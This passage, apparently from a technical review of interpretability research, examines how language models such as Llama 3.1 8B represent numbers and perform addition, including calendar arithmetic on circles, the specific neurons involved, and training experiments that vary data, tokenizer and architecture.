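is positive only when the tens digit of s is 5. A range rule needs a longer wave or the straight line in the helix. Anthropic's researchers take this view of much of what they found. They describe their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock's calculations, and consider the two lines of research complementary.

But some rules do not fit the helix. Its circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which cannot give a number's residue mod 3, 7 or 11. Nikankin's team included these divisors among their rules but left out 12 and 14, which no neuron matched. Anthropic's researchers also found important features for numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and could not describe these features as waves. The helix of the sum fits worst in Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model with the most detailed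 evidence for rules.

Models' mistakes do not show whether they add with a true algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama 3's imperfect accuracy with the reliability of such an algorithm, but a model that adds angles would also make mistakes if its angles were slightly wrong, as GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 suggest.

A more serious difficulty for the bag of heuristics is that most of its addition rules concern the result. A neuron that fires when the sum is between 150 and 180 needs information about the sum, and Anthropic's researchers show that a simple neuron cannot get this directly from the two numbers. Suppose that a neuron adds up one contribution from each number and fires when the total, f, is positive. Then

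f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The neuron then also fires for a sum of 4 or 6, so it can't detect sums of exactly 5. There must be a step in between, which the lookup features provide in Haiku. GPT-J's neurons are also of this simple kind. Its intermediate step could be the Clock or something else, and the rules about the result would then only turn the finished sum into an answer. This limit doesn't apply to Llama's gated neurons, because they multiply two totals.

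In the toy networks trained on modular addition that Yip and colleagues analysed, the neurons add up to approximately the Clock's formula because their phases are evenly spread. Someone who examined those neurons one at a time might well call them a bag of heuristics, so looking at neurons individually may not be enough.

The two accounts therefore differ on whether the rules in a language model are arranged in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by rule and removed them but did not test whether neurons with the same period have complementary phases. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups by period and together point to the sum. This would be expected if, at least in that layer, the rules were parts of a computation on circles.

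## Months and weekdays in Llama 3.1: a test of the modular-addition result

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by adding 8, for August, and 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does the addition with the same components it uses for ordinary sums. The network trained on addition mod 113 instead adds in the modulus of its task. A pretrained model that did the same would add mod 12, moving halfway around a circle of 12 months from August directly to February.

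### Circles for months and weekdays

The prediction was reasonable, because pretrained models place months and weekdays on circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped features that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group captures. In GPT-2-small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

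The researchers then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 10 and 8 correctly, so having the circles does not mean that a model can use them to add.

In Llama 3 and Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the state at that token with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a question about the other day or month. They concluded that the models use the circles for modular addition, and suggested that late MLP layers run something like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. But the intervention only changes which month enters the calculation, so it would work just as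 well if the model first turned the month into a number.

### Why text produces circles

Circles can also form without any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from how often two words occur near each other. For two months i and j, they found that this depends mainly on the time between them:

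P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(time between i and j)

June is therefore related to August much as December is to February. The researchers proved that a word embedding trained on such statistics gives month number m the coordinates

aₙ cos(2πnm/12), aₙ sin(2πnm/12), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

If C falls off exponentially with time, as it roughly does in real text, the amplitudes aₙ shrink as n grows. The wave with n = 1, which completes one cycle a year, is then the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle.

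Karkada and colleagues found this circle in simple word embeddings trained only on which words occur together in Wikipedia. The circle remained even when they removed all the statistics on pairs of months. Other words also contain information about the seasons, since "ski" is more common near "December" than near "August".

The toy networks could learn the order of the numbers only from the sums, so a circle was evidence about how they add. But a language model would represent the months in a circle even if it never used that circle to add.

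### Accuracy before and after December

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time. They tried every starting point, with offsets of up to two full cycles. For offsets of up to one cycle, the model answered 82 percent of the month questions, 92 percent of the weekday questions and 97 percent of the hour questions correctly. The last two columns of the table cover all offsets and split the results by whether the answer comes after the cycle has restarted (in January, on Monday or at midnight).

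| Task | Offset up to one cycle | Offset in the second cycle | Cycle does not restart | Cycle restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

These figures imply that, with offsets of up to 12 months, Llama 3.1 solved all 66 questions that stay within the year but only about two thirds of the 78 that pass December. If the model added months on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The gap is what one would expect if the model first computes an ordinary sum, such as 15 for November plus four, and then has to convert it to a month.

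Accuracy alone is weak evidence, though, because it depends heavily on the wording. Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the month questions of Engels and colleagues, more than half of which require counting past December. That test used a different prompt and considered only the model's scores for the 12 months. When Feucht and colleagues reworded their own question to ask in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, accuracy fell to 19 percent.

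### Copying sums into month questions

Better evidence comes from copying parts of the model's state from one question to another. The researchers first had to find the parts that hold the starting month, the offset and the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds one such quantity. A swap within that subspace changes the state h₀ of one question using the state h₁ of another:

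h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

Each swap changes only what lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of the matrix R. The search adjusts R until the swaps produce the expected answers. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

For months and weekdays, eight-dimensional subspaces of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset worked in 93 to 99 percent of new cases across the three calendar tasks. Just after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. From there, the researchers could swap the answer itself, with success rates that ranged from 85 percent for months to 98 percent for weekdays.

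Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in the layer 18 MLP. In ordinary addition, this layer was also where the sum could first be swapped, which agrees with Yan's finding that Llama 3 can finish an addition without attention from layer 18 onwards.

The same layer could still do a different calculation for each task, so Feucht and colleagues copied states between the tasks. For example, they copied the state for "6+8=" into month questions, within the subspaces for both tasks. If month questions also produce an ordinary sum at this point, the model should answer February whatever the original question was. The swap worked in at least 40 percent of cases for each calendar task. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly.

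They also copied in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14, and never answered with a month. Over 60 percent of these swaps gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds in calendar questions because those questions never require them. A circle of period 100 would have this effect.

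With these swaps, the model also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer. For example, two months after January and five months after October are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. If layer 18 held only a position on a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 would be the same point, and no later layer could separate them. Llama 3.1 must therefore still hold the full sum at layer 18.

Llama 3.1 often computed the correct sum even when its final answer was wrong. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer should be June. On the month questions it got wrong, copying its internal state into an ordinary addition problem revealed the correct total in 63 percent of interventions. Many of its mistakes therefore come from converting the total into a month.

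*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) had already found that models number the months in a decimal way. It studied attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. The tokens "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" shared a feature that marks a position ending in 2. A code based on the 12-month cycle would not group February with "twelve" and "32".

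### The circle appears after the addition

Feucht and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the circle of 12 months directly. They found it at the starting month's token throughout the layers. At the last position, where the model adds, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

This negative result is less convincing than the swaps, because the probes searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues could see the circle for the answer only after they subtracted everything that the starting day and the offset explained separately. The probes might have missed a weak circle at layer 18 in Llama 3.1 for the same reason, but such a circle would not explain why the model distinguishes 3 from 15.

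The late circle affects the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave the same model similar questions and moved its state along the weekday circle at layer 28. The answer passed smoothly through neighbouring days, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved the state in a straight line, the answer jumped between non-neighbouring days. Layer 28 comes long after the addition, so this shows that the circle helps express the answer, but not that the model adds by rotating along it.

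At the input, the weekday circle may do little more than label the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1's state along the circle at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. In Llama 3.1, Gupta and colleagues found that such shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours.

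A model that represents weekdays as separate states could still add them with the Clock algorithm, since rotating by whole days requires only seven positions. But with separate states, a neat circle through the seven points is poor evidence that the model rotates.

### Steering months with probes for ordinary sums

When Llama 3.1 adds months, it uses the same circles as for decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on prompts such as "8+5=" to read the sine and cosine of the sum at different periods. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They also detected circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the model's states for months, weekdays and hours, none of which were in their training data.

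The researchers then used the probes to change the sum in a calendar question. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer July. To make the model answer June, they set the position on each circle to that of 6. If n is the new sum, T the period and r the original distance from the centre, they changed the readings of the two probes to

10 · r · sin(2πn/T) and 10 · r · cos(2πn/T)

On average, this changed the answer to the intended month, weekday or hour. Because the probes were trained only on ordinary sums, the result is strong evidence that the model uses the same number code for all these tasks.

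The factor of 10 makes the intervention much stronger than anything that occurs naturally. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January", but even at that strength it largely failed with "three months after January". Later layers evidently also use something other than these waves. For this reason, Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers are based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

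### How 28 neurons produce an angle

The researchers next looked for the neurons that write the sum. They kept the layer-18 MLP neurons whose output vectors lie far enough within the subspace for ordinary sums, using a cut-off chosen by eye. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP. With the same cut-off, 16 neurons passed for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

The table gives the model's accuracy after two kinds of ablation, with calendar offsets of up to one cycle. For some tasks, the intact model's accuracy differs slightly from the value in the earlier table.

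| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only these 28 in the MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Removing the other 99.8 percent of this MLP's neurons therefore did far less damage than removing these 28. The attention heads and all other MLPs stayed intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons are not a complete circuit for addition. The set is probably also missing some neurons, because keeping only the 28 caused mistakes mainly when both numbers were large. The researchers suspect the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

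Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons were selected only for writing to the subspace for the sum, so the selection did not guarantee this pattern.

Two idealized neurons with period 5 show how such a group can produce an angle. Suppose neuron A's output vector points to 90 degrees on the circle and neuron B's points to 180 degrees. The model multiplies each vector by its neuron's activity, which can be negative, and adds the results.

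| Sum mod 5 | Activity of A | Activity of B | Angle of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.31 | 72° |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 144° |
| 3 | −0.59 | 0.81 | 216° |
| 4 | −0.95 | −0.31 | 288° |

The total of the two neurons gives the position of the sum on the circle. Neuron B is positive only when the residue is 2 or 3, so someone who looked at it alone would see a rule about remainders.

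The six real neurons with period 5 are less tidy, but their outputs add up in the same way. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which belongs at 144 degrees on the circle of period 5, 72 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 36 degrees on the circle of period 20. In the researchers' plots for this question, the summed outputs pointed roughly to these angles. When the starting hour increased and the offset stayed the same, the summed output for period 5 rotated with it.

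The 28 neurons also show how gating can supply the Clock's multiplication. In 17 of them, one of the two readings that the neuron multiplies depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the offset. For example, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the offset has residue 1 mod 5. If the two readings were pure waves, their product would be

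cos(wa + φ) · cos(wb + ψ) = ½ cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + ½ cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The first term on the right is the one the model needs, a wave in the sum of the numbers. The second term depends on the difference between the numbers, and most of it has to cancel against the outputs of other neurons in the group for the totals to give the correct angle.

For ordinary addition, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers. Swapping the two numbers separately before this MLP was also harder, succeeding 62 and 64 percent of the time, so the model may already have begun to combine them. The evidence for a Clock-like multiplication is therefore clearer for calendar questions than for the sums that the account of the 28 neurons is based on.

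### The Clock and the heuristics in one layer

Nikankin and colleagues described Llama 3's arithmetic neurons as a bag of separate rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition as a rotation. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1, both descriptions fit. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, as rule neurons would. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected from losing a rule. The two neurons also write in opposite directions on the circle of period 2, so together they give the sum's position on it.

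The heuristics account is therefore right about what single neurons do, but wrong to claim that no common procedure connects them in this layer. Neurons that share a period work together, and each group does the same job for a different circle. The Clock account is right about the result and probably about the multiplication, but its pure form predicts smooth waves, which the gated neurons only approximate with a few sharp responses.

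This resolves only part of the dispute. All 28 neurons belong to one layer, while most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted into rules are in later layers. Some of their rules, such as those about remainders mod 3, match none of the six periods. The neurons in later layers might help turn the finished sum into an answer. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama 3.1 converts 14 into February, so the later layers could still contain a bag of heuristics.

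Some of the weekday evidence is also weak. Swaps between weekday questions and ordinary sums worked best with Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, making Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings to fit the results and cannot explain them. The ablations do not depend on the numbering, so they are better evidence that weekday questions use the shared neurons.

### The prediction after the test

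Results from the toy networks correctly suggested that a pretrained model would add with several circles and that groups of neurons would together produce an angle for the sum, but they were a poor guide to how it would handle the modulus. The toy networks' circles give the remainder directly. Llama 3.1 instead adds months on circles that suit decimal numbers, then needs a further step to get from the sum to the month.

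Goodfire attributes this to reuse, since a model with limited parameters gains from using one addition mechanism for many tasks. No one has tested this explanation by varying the training data, but it fits the difference between the two kinds of model, since a network trained only on addition mod 113 has no other addition mechanism to reuse. It also fits Llama 3.1's poor results on questions that state the modulus, such as "What is (5 + 9) mod 12?" The model does worse on these than on the equivalent calendar questions, although a general skill at modular addition would help with both.

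All the evidence for this two-step method comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and other models may not use it. On the month questions from Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B made 6 mistakes in the 66 that stay within the year and 13 in the 78 that pass December, a much smaller gap than Llama 3.1's. All but one of its wrong answers were off by one month. Either a slightly wrong angle on a circle of 12 months or a slightly wrong sum would cause such mistakes, and no one has tested which it is by copying Mistral's states between month questions and ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards, so it is unknown whether Llama 3.1 uses the same neurons to find the month four months before July.

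## Training runs that vary the data, the tokenizer and the architecture

*Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) provides the best evidence on what causes the differences between models. Fu and colleagues trained models from random weights and varied the data, the tokenizer and the architecture, but not the size. They mostly studied how these models represent numbers, and looked only briefly at how well the models add.

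Their standard model is a transformer with 12 layers and 320 million parameters, which puts it between GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL in size. It was trained on one pass through about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. It used Llama 3's tokenizer, so every number from 0 to 999 had its own token.

### Peaks and readable residues

The researchers examined the 1,000 number vectors in each model's embedding table in two ways. In the Fourier analysis, a peak at period 10 means that the vectors vary more strongly with that period than with neighbouring ones. A linear probe tests something stricter, which is whether a weighted sum of a vector's entries is enough to tell the number's residue. The researchers tested each probe on numbers left out of its training and scored it with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for lucky guesses:

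κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the modulus. Guessing gives a κ of 0 and perfect classification gives 100 percent.

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model the researchers examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. They also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write 150 more often than 149 or 151, and such habits are enough to give the counts a period of 10.

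A model's embeddings can therefore have peaks merely because they reflect how common each number is. Probes can distinguish such embeddings from ones that encode residues. Probes on the standard transformer reached a κ of 96 percent for residues mod 2 and 85 percent for residues mod 10, while probes on the raw counts performed at chance.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues also proved a theorem about the relation between peaks and readable residues. Let F(ν) be the Fourier component of the embeddings at frequency ν. The total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers is

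Φ(T) = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T − 1)/T)‖²

Peaks are necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read residues. If Φ(T) is zero, the average vector is the same for every residue, so a linear probe cannot separate the groups. But however large Φ(T) is, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can do noticeably better than chance.

The claim in the first half of the theorem, that no probe can beat chance when Φ(T) is zero, is slightly too strong. A zero Φ(T) only rules out a perfect probe. For example, if 0 and 2 both lie at position 0 on a line, 1 lies at −1 and 3 lies at 1, then the even and odd numbers have the same average, yet a cut at 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly.

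The proof of the second half uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The last factor is the number of times T fits into n. The table shows the positions of numbers 0 to 7 for T = 2 and A = 1, with a small and a large B.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position for B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
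| Position for B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

With B = 0.1, a single cut at 0.65 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 10, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best cut classifies only five of the eight correctly. For the numbers from 0 to 999, it would classify 501 of 1,000 correctly. But the wave of period 2 is equally strong in both rows, because in each row the odd numbers are on average exactly 1 higher than the even ones.

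The second row still contains the parity of every number, and a more complex probe could extract it. A linear probe is a useful test because attention heads and neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of their input.

The paper concludes that earlier studies, including those of Nanda and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues on GPT-2, were wrong to infer modular structure from Fourier peaks. This warning is fair, but it does little to weaken the main findings of either study. Nanda and colleagues also removed the Fourier frequencies and saw the toy network fail. Their training sums used all 113 numbers about equally often, so differences in how often numbers appeared could not have caused the peaks. Zhou and colleagues filtered Fourier components out of their fine-tuned model, and probes read the last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings of the original GPT-2-XL.

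Comparisons based only on spectra are weaker evidence that models represent numbers alike. Štefánik and colleagues found the same leading frequencies in eight models. They also found that the distances between number vectors follow a more similar pattern across models than the distances between other tokens do. Shared habits in how people write numbers might explain much of this agreement. The team's probes of the inner layers are better evidence because they recovered the numbers themselves.

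### What a model learns about numbers from text

Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and optimizer fixed and changed the training data in several ways to find out which features of the text make residues readable.

| Training condition | κ for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
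| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Each number isolated from all others | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled at random | Near 0% |

The researchers isolated the numbers by leaving the text unchanged but blocking attention between the stretches of text around different numbers. They swapped the numbers by replacing those in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, in their original order. They resampled the numbers by replacing each one with a random draw that kept every number as common as before. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in all conditions.

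The probe identified the last digit of 87 percent of numbers when the model was trained on the original text, about half after isolation and 36 percent after swapping. Isolation removes the other numbers, and swapping removes the link between numbers and words, but neither removes every clue to the last digit. So a model learns residues partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Words such as "minutes" or "dollars" could help, because times often end in 0 or 5 and prices in 9.

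The isolation result is harder to interpret than the swap result because blocking attention between numbers also hides part of the surrounding text. The shorter contexts in the table show that losing text lowers κ by itself, so some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 percent may come from the missing text.

Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that build word vectors based on which words occur near each other, reached 29.3 and 27.1 percent on the same text. The transformer did better than both, even when it could see only one number at a time.

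On the original text, κ was 63.5 percent for mod 5, 34.9 percent for mod 4 and near zero for mod 3, 7 and 9. The mod 4 value is barely above the 33 percent that parity alone would give, since a probe that detects only whether a number is odd or even can be right half the time.

Mod 5 scored lower than mod 10, although the last digit determines the residue mod 5, because a linear probe for mod 5 has to group numbers ending in 3 with numbers ending in 8, and these lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. κ depends on how the information is arranged as well as on whether it is there.

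### The effect of architecture and optimizer

The researchers kept the text fixed and compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the LSTM. These three are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs, and the LSTM dates from 1997. AdamW and Muon are optimizers.

| Architecture | κ for mod 10 with Muon | κ for mod 10 with AdamW |
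|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | Not reported | Near 0% |

The LSTM is a real example of peaks without readable residues. Its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's, but they lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differ greatly, much as in the row for B = 10. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

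Adding residual connections, which give a transformer its residual stream, raised the LSTM's κ to 39 percent for mod 10 and 85 percent for mod 2. The LSTM had only about half as many parameters outside the embedding table as the transformer, but residual connections add no parameters, so its smaller size cannot fully explain its lower κ without them.

Neither optimizer was better for every architecture. The researchers ran each with a single set of learning rates, so even the 13-point gap for the transformer may come from those rates rather than from the optimizers.

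Architecture is the least likely of these factors to matter when comparing toy models with pretrained ones, since nearly all the models in both groups are transformers. Their training data and tokenization differ far more.

### Training on sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained the same transformer only on addition, so the network was as large as a small language model but trained like a toy model. One version of the task used numbers of one to nine digits, so the longest filled three tokens. The other used all 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 999, so every number and answer was a single token. In both versions, they trained with each optimizer from two random seeds, for 3 billion tokens per run.

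All the networks trained on nine-digit sums developed peaks and almost perfectly readable residues for mod 2, 5 and 10, but none of those trained on single-token sums did. When the researchers projected the number vectors onto a circle and read off the last digit, they got 84 percent right for a network trained on nine-digit sums and 11 percent for one trained on single-token sums. Guessing would get 10 percent right.

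They attribute the difference to the remainders that long sums require. For example, to answer 123456 + 789987 = 913443, a network with three-digit tokens has to output 443 as the last token, which is the remainder when 456 + 987 = 1443 is divided by 1000.

| | Left tokens | Right tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 123 and 789 | 456 and 987 |
| Sum of the operands | 912 | 1443 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 0 |
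| Total | 913 | 1443 |
| Answer token | 913 | 443 |

Each answer token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

There is no token for 1443, so the network has to drop the 1000 and output 443. A good estimate of the total's size is not enough, because totals of 999 and 1000 differ by only 1 but require the tokens 999 and 000. The numbers in effect form a circle, as they do in the network trained on addition mod 113.

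Dropping 1000 from a sum doesn't change its residue modulo any divisor of 1000. For example, 1443 and 443 are both odd and end in 3. But 1443 is divisible by 3 and 443 is not, so the operands' residues mod 3 alone don't determine the residue of the answer token. This difference would explain why the networks learn residues for 2, 5 and 10. The pressure to learn these residues acts directly on the embedding table because the models also use it to score candidate answers.

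A sum such as 123 + 456 = 579 can be computed without taking a remainder. The network could treat it as addition mod 1000, mod 1111 or any other large enough modulus, or not use circles at all. With Muon, the embeddings had peaks at periods unrelated to decimal numbers. With AdamW, one seed began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. Even the successful run had no readable decimal residues, so a network can learn to add without them.

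The same lack of pressure may be why GPT-2-small added single-token numbers poorly until Zhou and colleagues gave it a pretrained embedding table.

These runs provide less evidence about carrying. To write 913 first, the network must already know that 456 + 987 exceeds 999. A carry cascades through a pair of three-digit tokens only when they add up to exactly 999, which happens in one of 1,000 random pairs, so a network could do very well on random sums without resolving these cascades. The researchers did not test sums with cascades separately.

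### Changing the tokens and the number base

The two addition tasks differ in length as well as tokenization, so the researchers also varied the tokenizer on six-digit addition alone. The network learned peaks and readable residues with three-digit tokens, but neither with tokens for numbers of up to six digits. This is close to the "gold experiment" that Singh and Strouse described, though for sums rather than general text. However, the larger tokenizer has up to a million number tokens, so each appears far less often in training, which could also prevent the network from learning how the numbers relate.

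Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, trained networks with the Pythia architecture on sums of numbers with up to ten digits, using one, two or three digits per token. Among networks that started from random weights, those with one digit per token consistently needed the least data. The researchers attribute this to frequency, since each of the ten one-digit tokens occurs much more often than each of the thousand three-digit tokens. The difference was small when they fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models, whose pretraining had already included multi-digit tokens.

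The same networks failed differently on longer numbers depending on their tokens. With three-digit tokens, a fine-tuned model got up to 90 percent of sums right when one number had 11 digits, which is one more digit than in training but still four tokens. Accuracy fell to zero when a number took five tokens. A model with single-digit tokens dropped the eleventh digit, so it treated 83186863480 + 3 as 8318686348 + 3 and answered 8318686351.

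In another case, the model answered 3968299534 when adding 39682995318 and 2. It again dropped the last digit, the 8, and added 2 to the rest, but it also added the 1 carried from 8 + 2. The carry was right for the correct alignment, even though the model had misaligned the digits. This suggests that the model computes carries separately from digit sums, as the small networks of Quirke and colleagues do, but it is a single hand-picked example.

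Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16 to see whether the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from decimal notation.

| Base | Residues that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The notation therefore determines the periods, at least when models are trained on sums. The missing residues in base 16 are harder to explain. Subtracting 16 never changes whether a number is odd or even, so by the argument about remainders, parity should be readable in base 16 too.

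The researchers explain this with the exact Chinese remainder theorem. A network can split addition mod 10 into addition mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into addition mod 3 and mod 5. It cannot split addition mod 16, because 16 is not the product of two smaller coprime numbers. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation. Base 12, which splits into 3 and 4, and base 9, which does not split, would test it further.

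### Gradual learning and grokking

When the transformer learned from text, its peaks and readable residues grew smoothly from the start of training. The networks trained on nine-digit sums also improved smoothly. Only single-token sums produced grokking, the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues studied in addition mod 113.

The single-token networks probably grokked because they trained on the same half a million sums about 1,000 times and could memorize them before learning a general method. A network that trains on text or on long sums keeps getting new examples. Grokking is therefore a product of small, repeated training sets, as it was in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, and its absence in a language model isn't evidence that the model adds by a different method. The rule neurons that Nikankin and colleagues saw develop gradually in Pythia could still be parts of a Clock-like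 computation.

### Whether readable residues help a model add

When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers on addition, the one pretrained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one pretrained on resampled numbers. These two models are the extremes of the data experiments, so fine-tuning the models in between would be more informative. If learning speed increased with κ, from swapped to isolated to original numbers, the case for residues would be stronger.

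Readable residues are not enough by themselves, since the smallest GPT-2 has them but failed most of the weekday and month questions from Engels and colleagues.

### Readable residues in larger models

The researchers ran the same probes on eight published models, two of which, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, are not transformers. The table shows κ as a percentage for single-token numbers.

| Model | Parameters | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
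|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
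| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Decimal residues are equally readable in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 scores higher than the researchers' own transformer, which has more than twice as many parameters, so the amount or kind of training text probably matters more here than model size.

The probe can read remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 mainly from the larger or newer models. But it does better on all three with Mamba 2.8B than with Falcon-Mamba 7B. The models also differ in training data and in the length of their embedding vectors, and the longer vectors in larger models give the probe more dimensions to use. The result for Llama 3 8B helps to explain why Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in that model with rules about remainders mod 3.

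The researchers also probed numbers up to 999,999, reading the state at the last token halfway through the model. The probes could again read residues mod 2, 5, 10 and 100 almost perfectly. The researchers call this a harder test because the last token does not determine the whole number. But that token always contains the last digit, and when Llama 3 splits a six-digit number into two tokens, the second token alone determines the residue mod 1000. The residue mod 7 depends on both tokens, and the probes could not read it in any of the seven models tested.

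### Whether anyone has varied size alone

None of these experiments varies only a model's size and then examines how it adds. The closest is a study of behaviour, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. It tested the models on adding a number up to 99 and a number up to 50, after showing them up to 16 solved examples. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly even late in training.

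Such models are large enough to add, since the even smaller toy networks of Quirke and colleagues add almost without error. But simple sums make up only a tiny part of a language model's training data.

The larger Pythia models were more accurate on numbers that occurred more often in the training text. This could be because the models learn about each number from examples of its use, but common numbers may also be easier to add for other reasons.

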